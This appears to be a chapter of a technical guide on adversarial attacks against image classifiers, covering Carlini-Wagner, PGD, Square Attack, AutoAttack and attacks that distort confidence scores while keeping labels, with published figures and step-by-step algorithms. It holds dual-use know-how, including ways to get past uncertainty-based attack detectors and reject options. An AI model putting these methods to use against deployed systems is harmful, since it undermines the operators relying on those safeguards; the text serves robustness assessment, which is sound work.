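An attack that uses logits instead of softmax probabilities is much harder to block by accident. Defensive distillation, a training method then considered a strong defence, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. This pushed the softmax probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy usually rounded to zero, so older attacks had no direction to follow. The margin objective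 still had a usable gradient, and their attack succeeded on every image they tried.

An L0 budget needs a different search because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues starts with an unchanged image and greedily picks pixels to alter. Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel free to change, run their L2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. For random target labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better of two versions of the earlier attack.

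An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo very small changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted an attack as successful only if it survived rounding. On ImageNet, they could still make the classifier output any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. FGSM and PGD need only two changes to become targeted: the loss now uses the target class t, and the attack lowers it instead of raising it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version of FGSM as

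x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, t)).

The size of the change an attack needs depends heavily on the target label. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, the average L2 change was 0.32 when any wrong label counted as success, 0.96 for a random target, and 2.22 for the least likely label. A report of a targeted attack should therefore state how the assessor chose the targets.

Targeted attacks are useful even to an assessor who doesn't care which wrong label appears. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared an untargeted attack from five random starts with a targeted version aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version found more errors in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one network, the measured robust accuracy fell from 48.4 to 35.9 per cent. This is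 probably because an untargeted search moves towards the wrong class that seems closest at the start, even though the boundary with another class may be easier to cross.

### Square Attack: searching by queries alone

An attacker who can only query a classifier has no access to its gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead uses random search, which tries a change to the input, keeps it if it lowers the loss, and otherwise undoes it. The loss is the margin, here the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

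1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly adding or subtracting ε in each colour channel of each stripe.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, set the whole square to either the original values plus ε or the original values minus ε, and clip anything outside the valid range.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and discard it if not.
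4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

The side of the square is √(p × w²), rounded to a whole number, where w is the width of the image and p is the fraction of pixels to change. For an image 224 pixels wide, a p of 5 per cent gives a side of 50 pixels. When the schedule halves p, the side shrinks to 35. The attack makes quick progress with large squares early on, then refines the result with smaller ones, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size.

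Square Attack works even though ordinary random noise barely affects a classifier, because it keeps only the changes that lower the margin and uses nearly the whole perturbation budget at every step. Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that square patches suit convolutional networks, which process images through small filters that each cover a block of neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, their untargeted attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method.

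The attack needs the class scores, because an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether the margin has fallen. It can also need thousands of queries for one image, which a system that limits or monitors queries might not allow. But it works even when a defence has made the gradients useless, which is a great advantage for an assessor. Obadinma and colleagues built their calibration attacks on PGD and Square Attack, with the label held fixed.

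### AutoAttack and comparable results

By 2020, researchers had published many defences whose reported robustness later collapsed. Developers generally chose the attack, the step size and the number of steps themselves, so two published figures for robust accuracy might not be comparable. Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

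- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which runs for 100 steps and looks for any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a new margin loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best input found so far.

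The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), solves the problem of very large logits. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves every label and the DLR unchanged. The probability of the second class, however, becomes about exp(−1000), which the computer stores as zero, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. Croce and Hein found a real case on CIFAR-10. With the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, one network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 79.7 per cent, but the full set of attacks reduced this to 40.2 per cent.

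AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks succeed on different inputs. On another CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made, while Square Attack alone reduced robust accuracy to 20.4 per cent. Combining all four attacks lowered it to 18.5 per cent, whereas the original paper had reported 52.4 per cent.

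Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs did not involve randomness. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One MNIST model fell from 64.3 per cent to zero, while the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0 to 44.0 per cent. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. Ledda and colleagues give an example of a model whose robustness it overestimated. Its fixed settings make scores comparable, but an attacker can adapt to a particular defence.

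### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four main lists. The table gives the most robust model on each list. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correct predictions that the attack makes wrong.

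| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

The best robust accuracies have risen substantially since Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, in which the top CIFAR-10 model scored 59.5 per cent at 8/255 and the only ImageNet model tested at 4/255 scored 27.6 per cent. But the best CIFAR-10 model in the table still loses a fifth of its correct answers to changes that few people would notice, and the table's ImageNet model loses the same share at half that L∞ budget. Both models are also far above the mean robust accuracy, which was 53.4 per cent for the 98 models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ list and 46.7 per cent for the 30 on the ImageNet list.

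Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so its standings may omit later improvements. The standings also apply only to the benchmark's datasets, norms and budgets. For example, a score at a budget of 8/255 is of little use to an operator whose attacker can put a sticker on a road sign.

### What happens to the confidence

These attacks also change the confidence score, though they don't target it. When an input is just over the boundary, the classifier's confidence is low because the new class scores only slightly higher than the old one. In the linear example, a budget of 0.016 moves the margin from 3 to −0.2, and the classifier predicts B with a confidence of 0.55. A budget of 0.04 moves the margin to −5 and raises the confidence in B to 0.99.

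The Carlini-Wagner parameter κ controls this directly. If the target class leads every rival by κ in logits, and there are K classes, the confidence in the wrong label is at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−κ)).

With ten classes, this minimum is 0.1 for κ = 0 and 0.94 for κ = 5. FGSM has no such control. It makes the largest change allowed even when a smaller one would be enough, and the classifier is often very confident in the wrong label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of attacked images with a mean confidence of 97.6 per cent. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a similar network misclassified 87.2 per cent with a mean confidence of 96.6 per cent.

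Confident errors also transfer better, so an input built to fool one model is more likely to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training data, attacked one and tested the resulting inputs on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100 per cent. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that rate required a κ of 40. This is probably because two models' boundaries lie in slightly different places, so an input that only just crosses the first model's boundary may still be on the correct side of the second's. A black-box attacker who relies on a stand-in model therefore has good reason to aim well past the boundary, although this requires a larger change to the input.

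A system that rejects predictions below a confidence of 0.9 will catch most misclassified inputs that lie just over the boundary. FAB returns such inputs, and Square Attack stops at the first change of label, so neither is a fair test of the system. The assessor has to continue the attack after the label changes, for example by raising κ, and count the errors that the system accepts.

### Changing the label without alerting a detector

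Some systems try to detect attacked inputs by measuring the uncertainty of the network's predictions. One method uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. The detector runs the same input through the network many times with different units switched off, and flags the input if the outputs disagree. An attack tuned to the complete network may not fool all these reduced versions, so their disagreement can reveal the attack.

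The attacker can respond by including the detector in the objective. The search can average its loss over many random selections of units, until nearly all the reduced networks give the same wrong label. Carlini and Wagner later showed that an attack can get past dropout-based detection, and Ledda and colleagues report a success rate of 98 per cent on CIFAR-10, though with large perturbations. A label can therefore be wrong even when the reduced networks all give it, but the detector might fail less often against an attacker limited to small perturbations.

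Grosse and colleagues pursued the same goal with what they called high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples. They studied Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights and so return an uncertainty estimate along with the confidence. Because these estimates change too abruptly for an attack to follow their gradients easily, the researchers used a smoother model, a Gaussian process classifier, as a substitute. They found that both the confidence and the uncertainty could look normal even though the label was wrong. A second score is therefore not an independent safeguard if the attacker can optimise against both.

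Both attacks manipulate uncertainty, yet they are still prediction-targeted. Their goal is to find an input x̃ within the budget for which

ŷ(x̃) ≠ y and u(x̃) ≤ τ,

where ŷ is the predicted label, y the true one, u the uncertainty and τ the detector's threshold. An input with very low uncertainty and the correct label would count as a failure.

An assessor should measure the damage as the share of attacked inputs that are both misclassified and accepted. Robust accuracy alone doesn't distinguish flagged errors from accepted ones, and the detection rate alone could be high simply because the detector also flags many correct predictions.

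## Building attacks that keep the label and distort confidence

An attacker who wants to keep the label can use the same gradients and queries as one who wants to change it, but the altered input has to stay on the original side of the decision boundary. Ledda and colleagues write the problem for a single input x as

minimise γ × p_ŷ(x + δ) over all changes δ within the budget ε,

subject to p_ŷ(x + δ) ≥ p_c(x + δ) for every class c.

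Here ŷ is the label predicted before the attack, and p_c is the probability the classifier gives to class c. Setting γ to 1 lowers the confidence, and setting it to −1 raises it.

The attacker can easily stay within the L∞ budget by clipping each pixel. Keeping the label is harder, because no comparable formula finds the nearest image that a deep network still classifies as ŷ. The attacker has to try a change, check the label, and backtrack if the label is different. How the attack backtracks can affect the damage more than whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access.

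### ACE: one step, then retreat

Galil and El-Yaniv call their method the Attack on Confidence Estimation, or ACE. For each image it works as follows:

1. Ask the classifier for its label, ŷ.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in ŷ with respect to every pixel, and keep only the signs.
3. If ŷ is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If ŷ is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
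4. Ask for the label of the altered image. If it is still ŷ, return that image.
5. Otherwise halve ε and go back to step 3. After 15 failed tries, return the original image.

This attack applies FGSM to the confidence instead of the loss and adds a check at the end. It computes the gradient only once, so each retry moves the image in the same direction by a different distance. The fifteenth try uses a step of ε/16,384, small enough that the attack should rarely run out of tries.

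Halving can reduce ε more than is needed to keep the label, as in the linear classifier from the first section. Its image of class A has a margin of 3, and an attack lowers the margin by 200 × ε. With ε = 0.02 the margin would fall to −1 and the label would change, so ACE halves the step to 0.01, which gives a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. An ε just under 0.015 would also have kept the label but lowered the confidence to almost 0.5, so ACE leaves a third of the usable change unused. Multiplying ε by 0.9 at each retry instead of 0.5 would lead to a step of 0.0146 and a confidence of 0.52, but would require two more queries. Galil and El-Yaniv chose the factor of a half arbitrarily and expected more gradual shrinking to do more damage.

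A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient in step 2. Galil and El-Yaniv compute it on a stand-in, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks that they trained on ImageNet. The labels in steps 1 and 4 still come from the target itself, so the attack needs at most 16 queries per image and no confidence scores. Because the attack checks every label against the target, the target's accuracy stays exactly the same however poor the stand-in is. A poor stand-in only makes the attack less effective, which the attacker cannot detect without seeing the target's confidence scores.

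### What ACE did to ImageNet classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using softmax confidence. For ResNet50 at ε = 0.005, the black-box attack raised the AURC from 69.9 to 436.9 and left accuracy unchanged at 76.01 per cent. All AURC values here are multiplied by 1,000.

Two benchmarks help to interpret such figures: the error rate, e, which random scores give on average, and the worst possible ranking, which puts every wrong prediction above every right one. The selective risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e, and e/c at any higher coverage c, which gives an area of

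worst AURC = e + e × ln(1/e).

ResNet50's error rate is 0.24, so random scores would give about 240 and the worst possible ranking would give 582. The table adds these benchmarks to the published results.

| Network | Clean | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Random scores | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
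| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

The black-box result is far worse for ResNet50 than for the other four networks, probably because the stand-in consisted entirely of ResNet50s. The ResNet50 result therefore applies to an attacker who has guessed the target's architecture. At the same budget, the attack more than doubled the AURC of the other networks, but their scores still ranked predictions better than chance. With ten times the budget, the black-box attack made the scores of all five networks rank predictions worse than chance.

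With white-box access, ACE came within 8 per cent of the worst possible ranking on every network. After the attack, almost all of EfficientNetB0's top 20 per cent of predictions by confidence were wrong. The network misclassifies 22 per cent of images, so the attack had moved nearly all of its errors to the top of the ranking.

AURC values are hard to compare without these benchmarks. At the same budget on CIFAR-10, the AURC of a ResNet18 rose from 6.5 to 175. This is close to 200, the value the worst ranking would give at the network's error rate of only 5 per cent, though it is lower than the ImageNet figures.

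In the white-box tests, a budget of only 0.0005 brought ResNet50's AURC to 269, worse than chance. However, ACE does not round the image, and saving it in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, would erase a change that small. A change of 0.0025, which ACE tries after halving 0.005 once, would round up to a full step, larger than the change that had passed the label check. The smallest budgets therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network. If the attacker can only submit image files, the assessor should round the image before checking the label.

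A larger budget sometimes did less harm at high coverages. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a very long step may overshoot, because the gradient describes the network only near the original image. They propose taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each, as PGD does, but say the effect may be inherent in black-box attacks. Until someone has tested the multi-step version on the system being assessed, an assessor should try several budgets up to the limit and keep the most harmful result for each image.

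### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues build their attacks on repeated small changes from the start. Each attack lowers a loss that depends on its aim:

- The underconfidence attack minimises p_ŷ − maxⱼ≠ŷ pⱼ, the gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p_ŷ.
- The maximum miscalibration attack runs the underconfidence attack on inputs that the classifier gets right and the overconfidence attack on those it gets wrong.
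- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each input, where K is the number of classes, and raises or lowers the confidence towards it.

All four use the same acceptance rule. The attack proposes a change, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen and the label is still ŷ. Otherwise, it continues from the last accepted image. The current image therefore always has the original label, so the attacker can stop at any time with a usable result. The search ends automatically when the loss drops below 0.01 or the iterations run out.

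The black-box version uses Square Attack to propose changes to the image. Obadinma and colleagues removed Square Attack's first step, which covers the whole image with stripes, because it tended to change the label immediately. They attacked 500 test images from each dataset with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 1,000 iterations, and averaged the results over three training runs. That budget is nearly 13/255, about 1.6 times the 8/255 common in tests of robust accuracy. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The model's accuracy was 88.1 per cent throughout.

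| Attack | ECE | Mean confidence | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | – | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 72.9 | 41.5 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 68.9 | 42.7 |

The maximum miscalibration attack increased the ECE nearly twelvefold with an average of about 73 queries per image. Other models and datasets gave similar results. On the same ResNet-50 architecture, the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.397 for Caltech-101 and from 0.019 to 0.419 for a dataset of German traffic signs. The ECE of a Vision Transformer (ViT), which relies on attention instead of convolutional filters, rose from 0.064 to 0.616 on CIFAR-100. Larger models were not clearly more resistant. ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers ended with ECEs of 0.531, 0.606 and 0.539,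 although the attack needed more queries on the larger ones, with means of 53, 73 and 81.

Obadinma and colleagues also ran the attacks with an L2 budget of 5 and found them less damaging. The ECE after maximum miscalibration was lower in all six combinations of network and dataset (0.496 instead of 0.606 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100). This does not show that one norm is safer than the other, because the budgets are not equivalent. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 moves it an L2 distance of 19.4, about four times the L2 budget.

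The random confidence attack is meant to be harder to recognise, because its scores look more ordinary than a mass of values near 0.5 or 1 and a defender cannot predict the direction of the error for a given input. But the published algorithm ends the search only when the confidence exactly equals the target, and a search that moves in jumps will almost never land there. The reported averages suggest that the search often overshot the target. On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack could lower the ResNet's confidence to 0.465 on average, so an attack that stopped at its random targets should have finished with a mean of around 0.6. The reported mean is 0.514, close to what would result from pushing each input's confidence as far as possible in the direction of its target. A reimplementation should end the search as soon as the confidence reaches or passes the target.

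### Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it

The overconfidence attack took a median of one query because at least half the images started with a confidence so close to 1 that the attack could hardly raise it. Its lower average in the table, 16 queries against 74, is therefore weak evidence that overconfidence is easier to induce.

For a fairer test, Obadinma and colleagues therefore selected images on which the classifier's confidence was within one percentage point of 80 or 90 per cent, then counted the queries needed to lower or raise it by ten points. Lowering confidence took fewer queries on average in all twelve comparisons.

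| Network, CIFAR-100 | Starting confidence | Queries to lower by 10 points | Queries to raise by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ViT | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| ViT | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

The comparisons that start from 90 per cent confidence exaggerate the difference, because a ten-point increase would require 100 per cent, which a softmax score can only approach. On average, the ResNet reached 99.0 per cent and the ViT 97.1.

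Part of the remaining difference comes from the shape of the softmax function. With two classes, a confidence of p corresponds to a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)). Going from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the margin by 0.54, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 changes it by 0.81, or 1.5 times as much. The ResNet's query counts for raising and lowering confidence from 80 per cent have the same ratio, 9.8 to 6.5. The ViT needed more than six times as many queries to raise confidence as to lower it, so another factor must also contribute. An attacker limited to few queries can change confidence more by lowering it, unless the targets are misclassified inputs whose confidence is already low.

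### The ceiling on miscalibration, and why the attack stops short

The ceiling of 1 − q/K on the ECE, for accuracy q and K classes, follows from looking at predictions one at a time. Count a right prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the distance between that number and the confidence. Grouping predictions into bins can only make such distances cancel, so the ECE cannot exceed their average. The predicted class always has a probability of at least 1/K, since no other class has more. A right prediction is therefore at most 1 − 1/K away from its confidence, and a wrong one at most 1. The two kinds make up shares q and 1 − q of the predictions, so

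ECE ≤ q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K.

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, q is 0.881 and K is 100, so the ceiling is 0.991. The measured value of 0.606 is well below it.

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations. This is unlikely on CIFAR-100, because the median attack there finished after about 42 of a possible 1,000 queries, and going beyond 500 iterations added little to the ECE.

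A better explanation lies in the loss. The underconfidence attack tries to close the gap between the predicted class and one rival, and it has nothing left to gain once the two are level. If those two classes hold nearly all the probability, the confidence stops near 0.5. With ten classes, an output of 0.5, 0.5 and eight zeros gives a loss of 0, and so does an output of 0.1 for every class, although the confidence is five times lower in the second case. If every right prediction stopped at 0.5 and every wrong one reached 1, the ECE would be

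0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 1 = 0.56.

The measured value is slightly higher because several rivals sometimes share the probability. Three classes that are level have at most a third each.

If right and wrong predictions fell into separate bins after the attack, the published mean confidence of 0.502 and ECE of 0.606 imply an average confidence of roughly 0.44 for right predictions and 0.95 for wrong ones. By this estimate, the attack had raised confidence in wrong predictions almost as far as it could. Nearly all the shortfall came from right predictions, whose average confidence stopped at 0.44 instead of falling towards 0.01.

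Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, identify the same weakness in the loss. They add that it pushes the rival class up and the predicted class down, so a step that is slightly too long swaps their ranking and breaks the label constraint. They replace the loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output and a uniform distribution, which is zero only when every class has a probability of 1/K. Minimizing this divergence favors spreading the probability over all the classes, even after two of them are equally likely.

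The shortfall makes no difference to a system that rejects everything below 0.9, because it treats a confidence of 0.44 exactly like one of 0.01. It matters more when a person or a later program uses the value itself. It also matters to an assessor who wants to report the worst possible ECE, because 0.606 is only what this particular loss achieved.

### Keeping the label in a gradient attack

Obadinma and colleagues found that white-box attacks did less harm than black-box attacks in five of their six combinations of network and dataset, although an attacker with white-box access should be able to do at least as much harm as one limited to queries. Their white-box version of maximum miscalibration, built on PGD, raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to only 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the black-box version. On the traffic signs, the figures were 0.226 and 0.419. The exception was the ViT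 on Caltech-101, where the white-box attack reached 0.488 and the black-box attack 0.415.

The strongest gradient steps are also the most likely to change the label. An attack that skips those steps makes little progress, so these attacks apply each step to only a random selection of pixel values. The underconfidence attack worked best when it left out 95 per cent of the values at each step. For the overconfidence attack, which moves away from the boundary, leaving out 20 per cent was enough.

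The coarse step size probably contributed. The attack took only ten steps, each of 5/255, about 0.02, or two fifths of the whole budget. In the linear example, one step of that size would lower the margin by almost 4 and change the label of an image whose margin is 3. ACE adjusts its step to each image, and with white-box access it came close to the worst possible ranking using a single gradient. The two results are not directly comparable because they come from different datasets and use different measures, but they suggest that PGD would do more damage if it shortened its step whenever the label changed.

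If a white-box attack does less damage than a black-box one, the white-box attack may be flawed. Someone who knows the whole network can still run the black-box attack on it, so the lower white-box figures cannot mean that the network is safer against a better-informed attacker.

### Attacks built on one network and used on another

Obadinma and colleagues also built underconfidence attacks on a ViT and tested the altered CIFAR-100 images on a ResNet-50. The attacks transferred only partly. Images from the black-box version raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104 and lowered its mean confidence from 0.916 to 0.780. Images from the white-box version raised the ECE to 0.196 and lowered mean confidence to 0.729. Attacking the ResNet directly produced an ECE of 0.540.

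The white-box version transferred better even though it did less damage to the ViT itself. This may be because Square Attack tunes its changes to one network's responses, while gradients may follow features that both networks use. Obadinma and colleagues did not test this explanation or try to improve transfer.

The transfer test also does not check that labels stay the same, which is the defining condition of a confidence-targeted attack. The search confirmed each label on the ViT, not on the ResNet, and the published results do not give the ResNet's accuracy under attack. That accuracy can be estimated from the ECE and the KS error, which are nearly equal for both the black-box and white-box versions. This suggests that the ResNet is either mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident in each case, and that its accuracy differs from its mean confidence by about the size of the ECE. The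 estimated accuracy is 0.88 for the black-box version, the same as before the attack, and either 0.54 or 0.92 for the white-box version, so the white-box attack may have changed many labels.

ACE avoids this problem by taking only the gradient from its stand-in and querying the target for the labels. An attacker who can submit even a few queries can also check any transferred image against the target, and shrink the change until the target returns its original label. Without any queries, the attacker can only make the change smaller and hope that the label stays the same.

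### Attacking without the true labels

To use ACE or the maximum miscalibration attack, an attacker has to know which of the classifier's predictions are correct, and even white-box access does not reveal this. Galil and El-Yaniv regard this requirement as a weakness of ACE for large-scale attacks. Researchers can use a test set with known labels, but an attacker facing new loan applications or medical scans usually doesn't have the correct labels.

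Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model in place of the true labels. The attacker raises the target's confidence where the two models disagree and lowers it where they agree. Suppose the target makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and the second model disagrees with 70 of those errors and with 50 of the 900 correct predictions. The attacker then raises the confidence of 120 predictions, of which 70 are wrong. If these 120 become the most confident predictions, an operator who accepts the top 12 per cent gets an error rate of 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent or less without the attack. But the attack also lowers the confidence of the 30 errors that both models make, which helps the operator reject them. A substitute is therefore most useful when its mistakes differ from the target's, but two models trained on the same data may well share many mistakes.

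Some attackers don't need to know the true labels because they only care which predicted label is accepted. In the lending example, the attacker can raise the confidence of every "will repay" prediction and lower that of every "will default" prediction. This helps good and bad applicants alike, but the lender can no longer use the confidence score to tell them apart.

The underconfidence, overconfidence and random confidence attacks need only the label the classifier predicts. The attacks Ledda and colleagues define are similar in this respect, since the attacker chooses one direction and applies it to every input.

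Attacks that don't use the true labels can raise ECE almost as much as attacks that do. On the ResNet-50, lowering every confidence produced an ECE of 0.540, compared with 0.606 for the attack that used the labels. Lowering confidence is the most harmful change when a prediction is right, and the classifier is right on 88 per cent of the inputs. On Caltech-101 with a ViT, the attack without labels produced a slightly higher ECE than the attack with them, 0.426 against 0.415, but the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

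Knowing the true labels helps an attacker far more when the target is a confidence threshold. If an operator accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, an underconfidence attack makes the system reject almost everything, and the operator will soon notice. Maximum miscalibration, which uses the true labels, gives wrong predictions an average confidence of about 0.95 and right ones about 0.44, so the system still accepts some predictions, but most of them are probably wrong.

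An assessor can test for attackers with and without the true labels by running the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks once each on every test input and keeping both results. The uncertainty span is measured in a similar way, but here the predicted label is held fixed. Using all the lowered scores or all the raised scores shows what an attacker without the true labels can do. Using the lowered score for each correct prediction and the raised score for each wrong one gives the maximum miscalibration attack. Judging correctness by a second model's answers instead shows how much of that damage an attacker could do with a substitute for the true labels.

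## Attacking ensembles, reject options and other uncertainty estimates

Softmax confidence comes from one pass through one network, so an attacker can follow its gradient directly. Many systems instead estimate uncertainty from several networks or passes, train a component to reject inputs, or measure how unfamiliar an input looks. The attacker then has to optimise a different objective, though attacking the softmax confidence often does more harm than attacking the estimate the system uses.

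### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. It averages their softmax outputs and takes the largest average as its confidence. An attacker therefore uses the gradient of the average, and a change to the input does little harm unless it moves most of the networks' outputs in the same direction.

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE, their one-step attack that leaves every predicted label unchanged, on an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. In the black-box tests, they computed the gradient on either a group of other ResNet50s or a mixture of EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG. With ε = 0.005, the attack raised the AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) from 63.8 to 279.1 using the ResNet50s and to 182.1 using the mixture. Random confidence scores would give about 224, because the ensemble's error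 rate is 22.4 per cent. An attacker who guessed the architecture could therefore make the confidence ranking worse than random, but without that knowledge the ranking stayed better than random. With ε ten times larger, both versions of the attack made it worse than random, with AURCs of 381.0 and 290.8.

The white-box results show how much protection extra networks give. The last column again gives the AURC of the worst possible ranking.

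| Target | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Worst ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 582 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 565 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 559 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 556 |

After an attack at the smaller budget, an ensemble of ten networks has half the AURC of a single network. At the larger budget, ACE comes within about 8 per cent of the worst ranking for every ensemble size, so ten times the computation adds very little protection. Saving the image to an ordinary file would erase the smaller change, as it would for a single network.

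### Dropout and SelectiveNet: the indirect attack

Like the dropout-based detector described earlier, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs an input through the network many times with random units switched off. The uncertainty estimate is usually the entropy of the averaged softmax output, or sometimes the variance between passes.

SelectiveNet is a network with a separate output, the selector, that accepts or rejects each prediction. Training optimises the selector and the classifier together for a chosen coverage.

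Galil and El-Yaniv attacked dropout networks and SelectiveNets in two ways. The direct attack follows the gradient of the uncertainty estimate, which is the entropy, the variance or the selector's score. The indirect attack follows the gradient of the softmax confidence from one ordinary forward pass and relies on the uncertainty estimate changing with it. The table gives the AURC after white-box attacks with ε = 0.005, for dropout networks that classify ImageNet and SelectiveNets that classify CIFAR-10. Before the attacks, every AURC was below 125.

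| Target | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, entropy, 10 passes | 587.9 | 625.6 |
| MobileNetV2, entropy, 30 passes | 587.6 | 622.9 |
| VGG16, entropy, 10 passes | 521.2 | 408.0 |
| VGG16, entropy, 30 passes | 433.9 | 502.9 |
| MobileNetV2, variance, 10 passes | 453.2 | 624.3 |
| VGG16, variance, 10 passes | 414.5 | 565.9 |
| SelectiveNet with ResNet18 | 132.1 | 150.1 |
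| SelectiveNet with VGG16 | 116.1 | 122.5 |

The indirect attack did more harm in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was VGG16 with ten passes, where the indirect attack produced an AURC of 408.0, compared with 502.9 with 30 passes. The NLL was nearly the same in both cases (3.78 and 3.73), so the lower AURC may be due more to how it was calculated than to a weaker attack. At the smallest budget, 0.00005, the direct attack on the entropy did slightly more harm.

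Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the margin. The gradient of an estimate based on random passes is probably also noisier. They add that a direct attack weakens with more passes, but their figures show this clearly only for VGG16 at the largest budget. For MobileNetV2, 10 and 30 passes gave almost the same AURC.

Random passes also weaken the guarantee that the label stays the same. ACE checks the label of the altered image, but the next set of passes may give a different label if two classes have nearly equal scores. In these tests, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, too little for an operator to notice, but an assessor should still check the label over many passes.

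Dropout helped a little against a black-box attacker. At ε = 0.005, MobileNetV2 had an AURC of 212.6 with 30 dropout passes, compared with 236.9 using softmax confidence. Without an attack, dropout's AURC was slightly worse, at 94.5 compared with 89.7.

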